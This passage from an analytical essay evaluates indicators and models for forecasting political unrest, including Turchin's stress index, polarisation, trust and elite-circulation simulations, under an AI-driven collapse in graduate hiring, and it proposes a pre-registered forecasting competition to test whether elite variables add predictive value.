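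Government debt figures appear every quarter, but debt can rise after unrest as easily as before it, because governments borrow to pay for relief and policing and to replace lost tax revenue. An AI boom could also hide fiscal strain, since fast GDP growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP.

Polls can measure trust in government as often as someone pays for them. The main doubt is about timing, because trust falls after a scandal or a violent crackdown as well as before one. People may also hide what they think. In a 1989 model by Timur Kuran, each person decides whether to reveal their private opinion of the government by weighing the discomfort of pretending against the penalties for standing out. When few people oppose the government openly, most discontented people hide their views, even from pollsters. People answer polls more honestly in a democracy with a free press, so trust is probably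 a better indicator there. If AI itself becomes a reason to distrust the government, as the experiments in Britain and the United States suggest it might, trust would also change faster than any other term in the PSI.

Polarisation is the indicator with the best forecasting record, though the PSI leaves it out. Experts code it once a year, as factionalism, for the Task Force model. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that they judge factionalism partly by low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model might be using unrest to predict unrest. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model, and the effect of factionalism did not change. Their result comes from partial democracies, however, and may not carry over to countries with strong courts and regular elections. AI could raise or lower polarisation without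 changing what the indicator measures. Unemployed graduates might deepen the division by joining rival parties, or reduce it by joining their opponents against a common target such as data centres.

Debt and the relative wage are therefore least useful for forecasting during an AI boom, although the PSI gives them as much weight as trust. Polarisation, trust and the hiring of young graduates look more promising, but of these the PSI includes only trust.

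### Slow data and a fast shock

Turchin's equations describe changes that take decades, but employers could stop hiring most graduates within two to five years. If the relative wage fell suddenly from 1 to 0.8 and stayed there, the PSI would be about 15 per cent higher after two years and 32 per cent higher after five. A 5 per cent error in one constant can change the index by about as much over a long run, so a forecaster could not tell a real warning from such an error.

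The data would also arrive late. The index matched unrest in Britain much better in five-year averages, but if a shock began in 2027, the first average entirely after its start would cover 2027 to 2031. It would come out in 2032, when the first graduates affected would be approaching thirty.

Short-range models have the opposite limitation. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts conflict deaths from the shape of recent trends, uses a six-month horizon because twelve months probably exceeds the limits of reliable prediction. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), which studies the 2024 uprising, forecasts only one day ahead. Its best model explained about 65 per cent of the variation in the next day's protests. The most useful predictors were violent attempts to break up protests, the number of events already under way,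 and deaths. Such a model can show whether a movement is growing, but only after the movement has begun.

Announcements of specific protests may give slightly earlier notice. *From Seasonality to Semantics* reports that in Egypt during the Arab Spring, a rise in Twitter messages about upcoming protests helped predict them, while the general volume of political messages did not.

A shock of two to five years is too long for these models and too short for the PSI. The Task Force model has a suitable lead time, but it was built for countries with weaker institutions. In 2017 Turchin and colleagues proposed linking separate models of slow pressures, rival factions and individual decisions. They also proposed tracking how people move between established elites, aspirants and counter-elites. In their scheme, aspirants either get a post, return to the general population or become counter-elites,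 whom the state may imprison or drive into exile.

A model like this could respond to AI much sooner than the PSI. Suppose that 1,000 aspirants a year compete for 600 posts and that a tenth of those who fail become counter-elites. That adds 40 counter-elites a year, or 200 in five years. If AI halves the number of posts, 700 people fail each year, and the five-year total rises to 350, with the increase beginning in the first year. But the result depends on the assumption that a tenth become counter-elites, and nobody has measured that share. The researchers described the approach as a plan, and two of their own examples show how much a working model would have to account for. Several Egyptians set themselves on fire before the 2011 revolution without starting an uprising. Five days before the protests began, *Time* explained why Egypt was not ready for a revolution.

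### Newer models of elite conflict

Jochim and Bornholdt (2025), two physicists at the University of Bremen, have since built simpler models of how one group of elites replaces another. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* simulates an upper class in which some people depend on others. Each person holds one political view. If someone disagrees with a person they depend on, the more powerful person replaces them with an ally. If the two agree, the more powerful person gains another dependant. New views appear at random. In some simulations, one view dominates for a long time and then collapses, and a long period of disunity may follow.

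The allegiance of the ten most powerful people was a useful warning sign because their support for the dominant view tended to fall before support in the whole elite did. This resembles the theory's account of Ukraine in 2014, where the government fell after powerful people changed sides. The indicator would also be easy to track, since analysts need to follow only a few people. But Goldstone has observed that "elites typically hide their disloyalty until they see an opportunity to act", so the warning may appear only at the last moment.

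This model has a fixed number of elites, so elite overproduction cannot happen in it. Jochim and Bornholdt suggest adding overproduction as an extension. They have not fitted the model to any country, and its time steps do not correspond to years.

Their second model, in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026), has 2,500 people on a grid. People may adopt a neighbour's opinion, and are more likely to if it is already popular, but they never return to an opinion they have given up. The warning sign is fragmentation, which in the model rises well before a new opinion takes over. Fragmentation equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each opinion. If 90 per cent of people hold one opinion and 10 per cent another, it is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2. If the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it is 2.6. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective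 number of parties in a parliament, so analysts could calculate fragmentation from election results or polls.

The physicists also tested whether violence comes in waves, by checking whether five-year periods with many events tend to follow one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that each period closely matches the one before, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated. After removing changes that took longer than a century, they found a correlation of 0.55 for wars within China and 0.38 for deadly riots in the United States, but less than 0.1 for every European country. The European records are sparse and include non-violent disturbances, so waves may exist there but be hard to detect. Still, these results give more support to a forecast that American unrest will continue for some years than to the same forecast for France or Italy.

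### A fair test

A fair test would compare forecasts made with and without elite variables, in many countries, before anyone knows the results. The second VIEWS competition shows that this is practical. Its organisers announced the rules in April 2023, and teams submitted their final forecasts in June 2024 for the following twelve months. The organisers also published benchmarks in advance, one of which simply used the deaths in each place over a recent year as the possible future outcomes.

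The same arrangement could work for unrest. The organisers would choose about forty countries with data on wages, debt, polls and graduate employment, including some that have been calm for decades. They would name the source of the event counts and set separate thresholds for peaceful demonstrations, riots and political deaths, since the 2010 forecast did well on some of these and Turchin's later forecast did badly on others. Each threshold would depend on the country's own history, because a normal year in France could count as a crisis by Japanese standards. Teams would then estimate each country's probability of crossing each threshold within the next two years and the next five.

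Everyone would have to submit the same series of models:

1. the country's own history of unrest, and nothing else
2. the same, with wages, the share of young people, debt and trust
3. the same, with polarisation
4. the same, with measured numbers of aspirants and elite posts
5. the same, with monthly hiring of young graduates

The fourth model tests elite overproduction. If it scores better than the third by a margin the organisers chose beforehand, elite numbers contain information that the simpler series lack. The researchers who studied Chile made a similar comparison after the event, and the elite term added almost nothing. The fifth model would show whether AI's damage to graduate careers gives an earlier signal. Modellers would have to use measured elite numbers, because a series calculated from wages could add nothing to a model that already included wages.

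The biggest obstacle is that serious unrest is rare. If it began in 5 per cent of country-years, a test covering forty countries over five years would include about ten outbreaks. If one model predicted eight of them and another predicted six, the difference could easily be luck. Counting milder unrest would help. If such events occurred in 30 per cent of country-years, and the indicator still predicted 80 per cent of them with false alarms in 20 per cent of calm years, 63 per cent of its warnings would be right. But milder events are less important, and forecasters would learn more about protest than about breakdown.

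Researchers could test the same models on more outbreaks by running them on past decades, one year at a time, with only the data an analyst would have had at that date, as Goldstone and colleagues did for 1995 to 2004. The live forecasts would still guard against choosing variables with hindsight. The organisers should report scores for each decade separately, because Bowlsby and colleagues found that accuracy can peak in one decade and fall in the next. The organisers should also count a wave of protest that crosses borders as fewer than forty independent results.

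Turchin's team plans to publish projections for twelve countries and could enter them in such a test by adding probabilities, thresholds and a scoring date. Twelve countries are too few for a conclusive result, but other teams could forecast the same countries with simpler models and compare the scores. If the elite variables did not improve the scores, governments would have no reason to collect them for early warning. Elite overproduction could still be a cause of unrest, because a pressure that is high in every rich country at once cannot help forecasters predict which of those countries will have unrest.
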